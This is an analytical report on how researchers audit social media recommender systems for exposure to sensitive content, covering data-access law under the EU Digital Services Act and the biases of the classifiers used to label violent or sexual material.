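AlgorithmWatch and the European Data Journalism Network asked 26 volunteers to install an add-on and follow 37 professional creators, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion and beauty. The add-on opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded the posts at the top of the feed. Google's image-recognition software checked the posts for women in bikinis or underwear and bare-chested men. Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, reported in *Undress or fail* that such pictures appeared in 21% of the creators' 1,737 posts but in 30% of their posts that volunteers were shown. Pictures of women in bikinis or underwear were 54% more likely to appear in the feeds, and pictures of bare-chested men 28% more likely, while pictures of food and landscapes were about 60% less likely.

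The accompanying analysis by Schacht (2020), in *Undress or fail*, uses a slightly different sample, with 1,831 posts and 2,924 sightings of posts in volunteers' feeds:

| | Share of posts created | Share of posts seen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in bikinis or underwear | 13.3% | 20.8% | 1.56 |
| Bare-chested men or bodybuilders | 7.0% | 9.5% | 1.35 |
| Any "racy" picture | 38.5% | 48.3% | 1.25 |

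These ratios could exceed 1 even if Instagram did not favor bare skin, because each volunteer followed only three creators and a few volunteers supplied much of the data. Suppose two creators publish 100 posts each, and swimwear appears in 30 of the first creator's posts and none of the second's. Swimwear then appears in 15% of all posts. If volunteers who follow the first creator supply three quarters of the sightings, swimwear would make up 22.5% of sightings in a neutral feed, and would seem 50% more likely to appear.

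Schacht dealt with this by comparing each volunteer's feed with the posts of the creators that person followed. Most of the volunteers with enough data still saw more bare skin than those creators had posted, but about a third didn't, which Kayser-Bril's article called "a small minority". The significance tests also overstated the evidence, because they treated repeated sightings of the same post as independent. Volunteers saw only 549 different posts. In a rough recalculation with 549 observations instead of 2,924, the result for women is still clearly significant (z ≈ 3.9), but the result for men is barely significant (z ≈ 1.8, against a threshold of 1.64).

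Facebook, which owned Instagram, called the research "flawed in a number of ways" without listing the flaws. It said Instagram ranked posts by what users had shown an interest in, not by "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". This explanation is consistent with the finding, since a system that predicts likes can promote swimwear without any rule about it. Kayser-Bril also pointed to a 2015 Facebook patent that mentions using people's "state of undress" to predict engagement, although this doesn't prove that the company used the method.

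About 1,500 volunteers eventually installed the add-on. In early May 2021 Facebook asked for a meeting and told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its terms of service, which prohibit automated data collection. Facebook said it would move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch didn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. Facebook also argued that the project violated the GDPR, because volunteers' feeds contained pictures of people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that volunteers were only viewing and sharing their own feeds, and that its server deleted other people's data on arrival, as anyone could check in the published code.

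AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July and deleted its data, since it couldn't risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. It made this public the next month, after Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political and other advertisements with a similar add-on. Facebook cited a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission, but the commission called that justification "inaccurate" and said it supported the researchers' project.

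### Legal protection in 2026

Auditors who scrape public pages have done fairly well in US courts. Meta lost a case against Bright Data, a scraping company, in January 2024 because Bright Data had collected the data without logging in and so hadn't "used" the service under its terms. X lost a similar case on the broader ground that federal law overrode its ban on scraping, as *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* explains on Eric Goldman's blog.

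The court case most relevant to auditors is undecided. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped tweets to study hate speech, claiming that the research had cost it millions of dollars. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2024, and X appealed. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which has filed briefs against X's position, lists the case as awaiting a decision after a hearing on 30 September 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's claims.

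Sock puppets and add-ons are in a weaker legal position because they have to log in. Morosini and colleagues cite *Sandvig v. Barr*, a US case about research that breaks platforms' terms, and had a law clinic check their plans. But that case was about criminal law, and a platform can still sue for breach of contract. An August 2026 ruling may help add-ons. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that customers who send Perplexity's AI agent to Amazon are the ones accessing Amazon's computers. AlgorithmWatch had said much the same about its volunteers. However, the ruling concerned a shopping agent and anti-hacking law, so it doesn't settle whether research add-ons break a contract.

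Companies can also change their terms of service. *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta changed its terms that October because the old wording left possible loopholes. In the EU, the Digital Services Act helps researchers obtain public data, but a volunteer's personalised feed isn't public.

Outside auditors don't need a platform's approval, but a platform that notices an audit and objects to it can stop it without going to court, by banning the auditors' accounts. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts during their audit and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so quickly that they couldn't run the audit there. Faulty proxy servers placed some accounts in the wrong country, which may have contributed to the bans. TikTok banned none of Pecher and colleagues' 68 accounts.

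### Volunteers, bots and missing posts

The volunteers in these studies aren't typical users. Clément Henin, a researcher quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022), thinks add-ons make this worse because only enthusiasts install them. He prefers donated data, provided that auditors can recruit a representative sample. Comparing each volunteer's feed with their own baseline, as Schacht did, handles this problem well when testing whether an algorithm promotes something, but doesn't help much when measuring differences between groups. If the teenagers who volunteer are unusually careful about what they watch, the estimated gap between teenagers and adults will be wrong even if the auditor measures each feed accurately.

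Sock puppets avoid that problem but may not behave like real users. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran hundreds of automated accounts on TikTok, and one that lingered on sad videos received a large amount of depressing content within half an hour. Finnish researchers repeated the experiment that December and didn't find the effect. Morosini and colleagues reply that their agents need only behave consistently and realistically enough to trigger personalisation, not copy people faithfully, because any constant bias disappears when the auditor subtracts one group of accounts from another. This works if the bias adds the same amount to both groups. But if a platform showed extra violence only to teenagers who linger on fights, an audit using agents that never linger would miss the effect of age.

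The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't see what the platform left out. AlgorithmWatch partly solved this on Instagram by collecting everything the creators posted, and Morosini and colleagues used X's chronological feed as a baseline. Neither method works for a feed like TikTok's, which draws on a huge catalogue and has no chronological equivalent. Internal documents obtained by Der Spiegel showed that TikTok deliberately held back some videos it expected users to like, which would have been very hard to discover from test accounts. Kayser-Bril conceded in the Instagram study that definitive conclusions would always be impossible without access to Facebook's internal data and servers.

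## The case for access compelled by law

Facebook held the data that Kayser-Bril lacked, and no law required it to share them. Supporters of compelled access want a public authority to decide what outsiders may study. It would publish its criteria and explain its refusals, which applicants could challenge. Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Deliver*, welcomed the EU's detailed rules as the end of a period when access depended on "platforms' goodwill or personal relationships".

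The case for compelled access is strongest where voluntary access and outside observation fall short. A company can drop a voluntary scheme when its owner changes, as Twitter did, and a company that expects bad results can refuse to join one. Researchers can run test accounts without the company's consent, but those accounts can't reveal what the company withheld from everyone's feed or the results of its own experiments. A law can require every large platform to provide those records. A regulator has no product to protect, so it has less reason than a company does to treat a hostile study differently from a friendly one.

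Companies would prefer to keep more control. In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025), researchers who helped prepare the EU's rules describe meetings at which platforms' representatives were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them. The official observer of a collaboration between Meta and outside academics described that collaboration as "independence by permission" and concluded that laws like the Digital Services Act (DSA) were indispensable.

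### Public data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data anyone can already see on the platform, and researchers apply directly to the company. The European Commission (2025) lists four conditions. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and collect only what they need to study "systemic risks" in the EU. They don't need a university post, so nonprofits such as AlgorithmWatch can apply too.

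The company makes the initial decision about whether an applicant qualifies, so this part of the law leaves it with much of the control it had before.

### An application for non-public data

Article 40(4) of the DSA covers all other data. Suppose a team at a Dutch university wants to know whether violent videos make up a larger share of what TikTok shows to minors than of what it shows to adults. The team must first connect its question to a systemic risk. This is easy because the DSA's list of risks includes illegal content, the protection of minors and discrimination. A study of whether men see more lawful violence than women would need a longer argument.

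*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, next requires applicants to consider whether public data would be enough. If not, they apply through an online portal that the European Commission opened on 28 October 2025. Under the European Commission's delegated regulation, every team member must prove that they belong to a research organisation, declare that they have no commercial interest in the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. The team must also describe the data it wants, explain why and for what period it needs them, and set out the risks to users' privacy and how it will limit them. Addressing the privacy risks would be demanding in this kind of audit, because viewing records can reveal sensitive facts about people.

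The team can apply to the Dutch regulator or directly to the Irish one, but the Irish regulator decides, because TikTok's EU base is in Ireland. It has 80 working days, or 16 weeks, to do so and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves the project, it sends TikTok a "reasoned request" that sets the start and end dates for access and how TikTok must provide the data. It also publishes a summary on the portal.

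TikTok then has 15 days to ask for changes. According to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, it can do so only by arguing that it doesn't have access to the data or that sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. In either case it must propose an alternative. The regulator then has another 15 days to decide, and considers how likely and severe the harm would be and whether the planned safeguards already deal with it.

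If TikTok still disagrees, it can request mediation at its own expense. The regulator needn't take part and isn't bound by the outcome. The rules allow 5 working days to request mediation, 20 to start it and 40 to finish it. A platform that took the full time allowed at every step could therefore delay a final decision until about seven and a half months after the team applied, even without an extension or a court case.

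The regulation does less for researchers whose applications are refused. They are told why, but only platforms can request mediation. Researchers would have to contest a refusal under the national law of the regulator that made it, which in most cases means Irish law. This is a real weakness for a view that relies on the right to challenge refusals.

The regulator also chooses how researchers get the data. TikTok might have to send the data to the university or put them in a secure environment. The regulation allows other methods, so a regulator could presumably order a platform to run remote queries with software like PySyft. Whatever the method, the platform must supply the documents needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and logs of changes. Documents like these could have shown what Dailymotion counted as a view and how its suggestiveness score combined violence with sexual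 content.

### Approval for a project instead of a query

Dailymotion staff reviewed each query. Under Article 40, by contrast, the regulator approves a project and a set of data, and researchers can then run as many analyses on those data as they like. The platform can't add conditions that aren't in the reasoned request, so it can't reserve the right to withhold an unwelcome result.

Researchers can therefore investigate follow-up questions freely, but only with the data they already have. In the earlier example, minors' impressions of violent content tripled one weekend. If the team's data include video IDs, it can check within minutes whether a single video was responsible. If the explanation lies in TikTok's ranking scores, which the team didn't request, the team has to go back to the regulator and may wait months. A helpful reviewer at Dailymotion might have released the extra field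 the same week.

Researchers could request every field that might be useful, but the regulator has to check that the data are necessary and proportionate. The law works better for auditors who know in advance what to measure than for those looking for something unexpected.

Approval also doesn't end the regulator's involvement. Mondaq notes that the Irish regulator can terminate access if researchers stop meeting the conditions.

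### The platforms it covers

The duty applies only to the roughly 25 services that the Commission has designated as very large. These include TikTok, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn, and several pornography sites such as Pornhub. Dailymotion isn't one of them, so vetted researchers can't require it to supply the totals that the audit lacked, and they still need its consent to see its logs.

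By contrast, a follow-up to LinkedIn's audit could use access compelled by law. Researchers could request the posts that were eligible for each feed, as well as those that reached the top, if they could connect their question to a systemic risk.

*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a September 2026 talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS explained that researchers have to apply separately for each platform. Comparing violent content on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram would therefore take three applications.

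### Eleven months without an approval

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Citing a Commission official, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained access at that point, though he thought the process was improving. On 16 September, Weller said that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

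By then, 80 working days had passed since the May count. For each of those 49 applications, the regulator must have refused it, extended the deadline or missed it, or the researchers must have withdrawn. Weller described several rounds of questions before a regulator will consider approval, which suggests that many applications were still at that stage.

One refusal is public because the applicants, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), described it in *If at first you don't succeed*. They had requested TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The request covered public posts that TikTok's research interface didn't reliably supply, and non-public records such as reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. They applied on the day the portal opened and received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026.

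The application failed on five of seven criteria. The regulator wanted more evidence of the team's independence from commercial interests and of its security arrangements, a better justification for the data and time periods, and a clearer account of what the team would publish. The team's members worked full time at two universities, but they also failed to prove they were researchers because the documents weren't in an official language of the Irish authority.

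Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They prepared the application like a research grant, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance, partly to see what would happen. Their case is therefore weak evidence that the Irish regulator is hostile to research. But two members of the team had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work, so a less prepared team would probably do worse. The absence of any approval after almost eleven months suggests that the problem goes well beyond one flawed application.

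### Asking for records nobody outside has seen

Applicants have to describe records they have never seen because, as Pierri and colleagues point out, only the platforms know what data they have. Suppose the team asks for TikTok's "violence score" for each video. If TikTok stores a policy code such as "graphic content, age-restricted" instead of a score, it could truthfully answer that the data don't exist, which is one of the two permitted grounds for objecting. A request for "any label or classification relating to violence" would avoid this problem.

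To help researchers, the delegated regulation requires each platform to publish a catalogue of its data. The catalogues don't have to be complete, since describing everything a platform stores could create a security risk, and researchers can request data that aren't listed. According to Weller, the catalogues so far are underdeveloped and highly superficial. GESIS was about to launch a website to monitor them. Researchers can also find clues about what data platforms hold in published source code, such as X's switch for counting posts by political leaning.

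Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data". Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms use this gap to narrow the term to aggregated, anonymised datasets they have defined in advance. On that reading, an auditor might get the average number of violent videos shown per user but not the distribution across users, and so couldn't calculate reach. The delegated regulation's examples of data include individual-level exposure and are strong evidence against the narrow reading. However, they appear in its preamble, which guides interpretation but doesn't create duties.

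Once regulators start approving requests, the published summaries should eventually make applying easier, because later applicants could copy the descriptions that worked.

### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has been more active on public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, one of which concerned researcher access. It found that X had set restrictive eligibility rules, delayed its reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked independent access, including scraping. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* concludes that platforms can't use prices to restrict research, reject applicants for their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. X had until mid-April 2026 to submit a corrective plan.

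The Commission's decision matters for outside audits because Facebook used a contractual ban on automated collection against AlgorithmWatch. It would help a project that scrapes creators' public posts to build a baseline. It probably wouldn't protect an add-on that records volunteers' personal feeds, since those aren't public. The Commission also rejected X's narrow reading of "systemic risk", which should help applicants for non-public data.

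In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's and TikTok's burdensome procedures and tools often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments on how users report illegal content, but its findings against Meta on researcher access remained unresolved (Stanciuc, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*, 2026). The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, but it increasingly settles cases by accepting commitments, as it did with AliExpress.

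No regulator has yet used the most important power in Article 40, which is to request records of who saw what. The Commission therefore can't punish a company for refusing such a request, and none of these cases tests whether a platform will hand over the records.

### Audits that platforms pay for

The DSA also makes very large platforms pay for a yearly audit by an outside firm, which checks whether the company meets its legal duties. The auditors can examine internal documents and systems without going through Article 40, so they seem well placed to measure exposure.

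In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. They looked at the transparency of recommender systems, the ban on using profiling to target advertisements at minors, and the ban on using sensitive personal data in advertising. The auditors had followed a general assurance standard whose methods come from financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed managers, watched employees carry out procedures, repeated some procedures themselves, and asked third parties for confirmation.

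These methods suit a ledger, whose contents are the same for every reader, much better than they suit a recommender. An auditor could confirm that TikTok has a written procedure for restricting violent videos, watch a moderator follow it, then repeat the procedure on a sample, without learning whether violent videos had become a larger share of what teenagers saw.

Solarova and colleagues found that different firms tested the same duty differently and reached inconsistent results. This is partly because the rules require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no thresholds, and leave phrases such as "plain and intelligible language" undefined, so platforms and auditors can choose their own benchmarks. Some firms also relied heavily on information from the platform, which is risky because that information can be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok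 gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. The firms also depend on the platforms for their fees.

*Beyond the Checkbox* proposes that auditors should also test how the algorithms behave, by simulating users and recording what the platform shows them. Its worked example is the ban on profiling minors for advertising, but an auditor could test exposure to violence the same way. Branislav Pecher, one of the four researchers behind it, also led the audit of TikTok that used GPT-4.1 to run its accounts. He therefore has a professional interest in the method, although the criticism of the existing audits doesn't depend on it.

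Simulated users would have the usual faults of sock puppets, but an official auditor could correct some of them. It could use the platform's logs to make the accounts behave like real teenagers, then check whether the logs match what appeared on the accounts' screens. The main new risk is that a platform aware of the audit might recognise the accounts and treat them differently.

### Britain and the United States

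Britain has moved towards compulsory access more slowly. In 2025 Parliament gave ministers the power to make rules on it. That July Ofcom, the communications regulator, set out three options: clarifying existing law, creating new duties for platforms that a regulator would enforce, or setting up an independent intermediary to manage access. An intermediary could in principle deal with several platforms at once, so researchers would not have to apply separately for each one, as they do in the EU.

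An expert taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, then spent a year gathering evidence and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers, as Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*. The taskforce report's lead author, Alexandra Boutopoulou, argues for acting soon. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to a court's approval, to new protections for American teenagers, and the British government expects similar ones for British users. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. Researchers lost two of their main tools when X ended free research access to its interface in 2023 and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later.

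The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40, only proposals such as the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. Its politics affect European access, though, because most of the platforms are American. Pierri and colleagues describe threats to use tariffs as leverage against the DSA and campaigns, some by platform owners, that present it as censorship. The Commission still adopted the delegated regulation in July 2025, a month before a deadline in its trade talks with Washington, but this pressure could make it more cautious about large fines.

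### The companies' objections

While the EU was drafting its rules, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly. According to Bruns, Weller replied that the same platforms regularly sell these data to customers. The platforms' position is therefore somewhat inconsistent, but that doesn't show that giving researchers access is safe for users. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, an academic collected Facebook users' data through a personality quiz and passed them to a political consultancy.

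The better answer is that access now works differently. The academic could pass the data on because he had a copy, whereas in a secure environment the data stay where they are, researchers have individual logins, and the operator records their access. A careless team could still publish a table detailed enough to identify someone, so the results also need checking. Users also don't get to choose whether researchers study their viewing histories. The case for compelled access has to rest on the claim that the public interest outweighs this lack of choice, which is easier to defend for a study of children's exposure to violence than for a general search for interesting patterns.

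Data protection law now gives platforms less reason to oppose researchers' access to data. Facebook argued that AlgorithmWatch's add-on violated the GDPR. Under the delegated regulation, a platform that provides the personal data specified in a reasoned request is meeting a legal obligation, which is a lawful basis for sharing the data under the GDPR.

Under the delegated regulation, commercial concerns such as trade secrets can justify changing how researchers get access, for example by adding security measures, but they don't automatically justify refusing it. Exposure audits also threaten trade secrets less than most audits do, because comparing minors with adults requires impressions, labels and ages but not the ranking model. Confidentiality may still limit what researchers can publish, and other scientists can't check results against data they aren't allowed to see. Goanta and Iamnitchi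 think that research on the most sensitive data may need new forms of peer review. Platforms have also restricted access to stop rival AI companies from training on their data. The ban on researchers having commercial interests should largely remove that worry.

Cost is a fair objection, although much of it falls on universities and the regulator. Each application takes up the time of a university's lawyers and security staff, and most end up with a single regulator in Ireland. Pierri and colleagues add that researchers often need data to win the grant that would fund the long process of applying for data. They recommend dedicated funding, along with standard categories of data, each with its own safeguards and model agreement. If impressions by age group were one of those categories, a second team requesting them could reuse the first team's paperwork, and the platform could reuse the extract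 it had already built.

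## Whether the label of sensitive content can be trusted

Impression logs, test accounts and volunteers' feeds all record what appeared on people's screens, but someone has to decide which items were violent or sexual. Some of those decisions will be wrong, and if the mistakes affect one group's videos more than another's, they can produce a false disparity or hide a real one.

Suppose 2% of the items in both groups' feeds are truly sensitive. A classifier catches 90% of them in either feed, but it also flags 1% of the harmless items in group A's feed and 3% in group B's:

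| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive and flagged | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| Harmless but flagged | 0.98% | 2.94% |
| Reported sensitive share | 2.8% | 4.7% |

An auditor would report that group B sees 1.7 times as much sensitive content as group A, although the two groups see the same amount. Perhaps group B watches more wrestling and swimming, which the classifier mistakes for violent and sexual content. The same errors could also conceal a real difference. If group A's true share rose to 4% and group B's stayed the same, the classifier would report 4.6% for A and 4.7% for B.

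### Correcting for known errors

Let r be the share of sensitive items that the classifier catches and f the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. Then

reported share = r × true share + f × (1 − true share)

and therefore

true share = (reported share − f) ÷ (r − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it for medical screening tests. The correction gives (0.0278 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.02 for group A and (0.0474 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02 for group B.

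The correction works only with each group's own error rates. If the auditor knew only the average false-flag rate of 2% and applied it to both groups, the corrected shares would be 0.9% and 3.1%, and the false ratio between the groups would grow from 1.7 to 3.5. Correcting with a single accuracy figure for the whole platform can therefore make a comparison between groups less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

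Auditors estimate r and f from a hand-labelled sample, which adds uncertainty. If they check 1,000 harmless items from group B and find that the classifier flagged 30, the false-flag rate is 3% ± 1.1 percentage points, and the corrected share could be from 0.8% to 3.2%. With 10,000 items, the range narrows to 1.6–2.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak classifiers, because the formula divides by the difference between r and f, which is then small.

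Labels are least reliable when the content is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of impressions break a rule, a false-flag rate of only 0.1% means about half of all flagged items are mistakes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, concludes that when around one case in a thousand is positive, a count corrected for classifier errors is meaningless unless the classifier almost never raises a false flag. Graphic violence may well be that rare in an ordinary feed.

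### Four sources of labels

A platform's own classifier can score every item, including videos the platform later removed. But the company built the classifier to enforce its rules and can retrain it at any time. Auditors can instead use their own model, pay people to watch the videos, or rely on reports from viewers.

People and models can disagree badly about whether a video is harmful. *MetaHarm* (Jo and Wojcieszak, 2025) compared labels from ten trained communication students, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo for 19,422 YouTube videos, all chosen because they looked potentially harmful. The students labeled 78% of the videos harmful and the crowdworkers 65%. GPT-4-Turbo, which received a thumbnail, 14 still frames and the accompanying text, labeled 54% harmful. All three agreed on only 29% of the videos. The definition of harm included clickbait, gambling and video games, so people might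 agree more about violence.

The crowdworkers spent about 44 seconds on each video and agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Repeated runs of GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.78 on the same scale, which measures only the model's consistency. Judged against the students' labels, the model did better than the crowdworkers, who did little better than guessing.

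Newer models do very well on clear cases. Mokhtari, Mancas and Vandenbulcke (2026), in *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?*, gave an audio-visual language model 799 clips, mostly from films and online videos. It reached an F1 score of 0.968. (F1 combines the share of violent clips that a model finds with the share of its flags that are right, and its maximum is 1.)

That result doesn't carry over to a real feed, because 62% of the test clips were violent. On such a test, a classifier that caught 97% of violent clips and wrongly flagged 5% of normal ones would have an F1 of 0.97. In a feed where 2% of the videos are violent, about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong. Also, few of the clips that Mokhtari and colleagues had people check were borderline. Two annotators independently answered "unsure" about a scene of threatening stares, and disagreed about one in which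 motorcyclists surround a car.

Auditors who write their own instructions for a model also have to define the content it should label. When Mokhtari and colleagues told a model to count giving orders as a threat, it marked 715 lines of speech as threats, many of them ordinary commands in films. When they limited the definition to threats of violence, it marked 129.

Viewers' reports are the weakest source for measuring exposure. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of impressions that broke the rules, and they point out that some users don't report content they were looking for. If group B sees twice as much violence as group A but is a quarter as likely to report it, group B will file half as many reports. Some reports may also be malicious. Respondents in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*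 (2024) thought other users' reports were the most likely reason TikTok suppressed posts that broke no rules.

### From a score to a label

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone picks a threshold above which an item counts as sensitive. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examines image classifiers, one of which gives each picture five scores, including one for "porn" and one for "sexy". This classifier flags a picture only if its "porn" score is above 0.7. A picture that scores 0.9 for "sexy" passes as safe, so an auditor looking for suggestive content would miss it.

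Lowering a detection threshold catches more sensitive items but also raises more false alarms. Mokhtari and colleagues had annotators mark violent or dangerous segments and note whether they relied on sound, and compared these judgements with a sound-recognition model's output. At a threshold of 0.3, the model detected a violence-related sound in 44% of the segments where the annotators had relied on sound and 12% of those where they hadn't. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised these figures to 71% and 41%.

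Moving the threshold can also reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 2% of group A's impressions score above 0.7 and almost none score between 0.5 and 0.7. In group B, 1% score above 0.7 and another 2% score between 0.5 and 0.7. Group A's measured exposure is twice group B's at a threshold of 0.7, but group B's is one and a half times group A's at a threshold of 0.5. Auditors should choose several thresholds before they see any results, and report the results for each. They also shouldn't read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the video is sensitive unless someone has checked a sample of videos with that score.

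A score that merges violence with sexual content, as Dailymotion's does, can completely hide differences between groups. If 3% of men's impressions are violent and 1% are sexual, while 1% of women's are violent and 3% are sexual, the merged share is 4% for both.

Merging also makes errors harder to correct, because classifiers detect some kinds of content much more easily than others. Among segments where annotators had relied on sound, the sound model at the 0.3 threshold detected a violence-related sound in 76% of shootings, 25% of fights and 11% of abuse, though there were only 18 abuse segments. If one group mostly sees shootings and another mostly sees fights, a single error rate for violence won't be accurate for both, and adding sexual content to the same label makes this problem worse.

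### Errors that depend on who is in the picture

Leu and colleagues ran three image classifiers on two collections of photographs that were supposed to contain nothing unsafe. Every flag was therefore a mistake, and they could compare the mistakes by the perceived gender of the people shown:

| Classifier | Web photos: women | Web photos: men | Everyday scenes: women | Everyday scenes: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
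| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Most of the wrongly flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing. Some of the gap between women and men may still come from the pictures, because nobody matched the two groups for clothing or pose. The CLIP-classifier's gap was about four times as large in the web photos, which came from a less selective collection. But Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of an image drove each decision, and this classifier relied heavily on women's faces. In one photo it relied on a woman's face even though the man next to her was showing much more skin.

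The same classifier wrongly flagged 8.4% of web photos of people with lighter skin, compared with 1.9% for people with darker skin. It wrongly flagged 12.3% of photos of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found a gender gap in paintings too, where two of three classifiers wrongly flagged women significantly more often than men.

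Commercial tools have shown similar problems. A Guardian investigation, described by the Pulitzer Center, found that software from Google, Microsoft and Amazon rated pictures of women as racier than comparable pictures of men. Microsoft's tool classified a US National Cancer Institute photo of a breast examination as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence.

The bias sometimes runs against men. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) used the same annotated web photos to compare older classifiers with vision-language models that explain their decisions. Two models were stricter with pictures of men and two with pictures of women. An auditor who switches to a newer model could therefore reverse the bias instead of removing it.

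These tests concern the people in the pictures, whereas an exposure audit compares the people who look at them. The classifier's errors can still bias that comparison if the groups see different people in their feeds. Suppose women appear in 60% of the harmless pictures in group B's feed and 30% of those in group A's, and men appear in the rest. At its error rates for web photos, the CLIP classifier would wrongly flag 11.4% of group B's harmless pictures and 6.0% of group A's. If only 2% of the pictures in each feed were truly sensitive, false flags would far outnumber correct ones. The Instagram study of bare skin was less vulnerable because the same software labelled both the posts that creators published and the ones that volunteers saw.

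### Lawful material that platforms hide

Platforms also use classifiers to decide what to restrict. Instagram, for example, uses AI to judge whether a post is suitable for teenagers under a standard based on the PG-13 film rating, according to Bloomberg Government's *Instagram Adds Tighter ‘PG-13’ Content Restrictions for Teens* (2025). If a platform wrongly labels a video about contraception as sexual and hides it, an auditor who relied on the platform's labels would measure a fall in the share of sensitive content and count it as an improvement.

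The best-documented case involves Instagram's search. User Mag's *Instagram blocked teens from searching LGBTQ-related content for months* reported that Instagram hid posts with hashtags such as #gay, #lesbian and #trans from everyone who had its sensitive-content filter on. The filter is on by default for teenagers, who got a blank page when they searched for these terms. Meta reversed the restriction after User Mag asked about it, and called it a mistake. Because Meta admitted the mistake, the case is unusually strong evidence that content can be suppressed unequally across topics and age groups.

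Evidence on sex education is weaker. The Center for Intimacy Justice surveyed 159 nonprofits, businesses, educators and creators who work on sexual and reproductive health. Thomas (2025), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that 63% of them had content removed from Meta's platforms. But those who had posts removed were probably keener to answer the survey, and some removals may have been justified. According to Context, words such as "breast" and "vagina" made platforms more likely to flag a post as sexually explicit.

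Reports from 2026 mostly concern suspensions. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) covers venues, publications and community figures who got their accounts back that September. In November, Assigned Media's *Meta has a Censorship Problem* cited the advocacy group Repro Uncensored's count of more than 50 LGBTQ+ accounts suspended in a week. These cases show that lawful accounts lose their audience, but without a count of comparable accounts they don't show that Meta suspends LGBTQ+ users more often than others.

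Demotion is harder to prove because the platform doesn't tell the user. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of people who believed a platform had secretly demoted them had noticed a drop in engagement, which can have many causes. In a Guardian test described by the AI Incident Database, a photo of two women in underwear got eight views on LinkedIn in an hour, while a photo of men in underwear got 655. Microsoft's tool had scored the women's photo 96% for raciness and the men's 14%. The result fits demotion by a biased classifier, but a single pair of posts can't rule out chance or differences in who was online.

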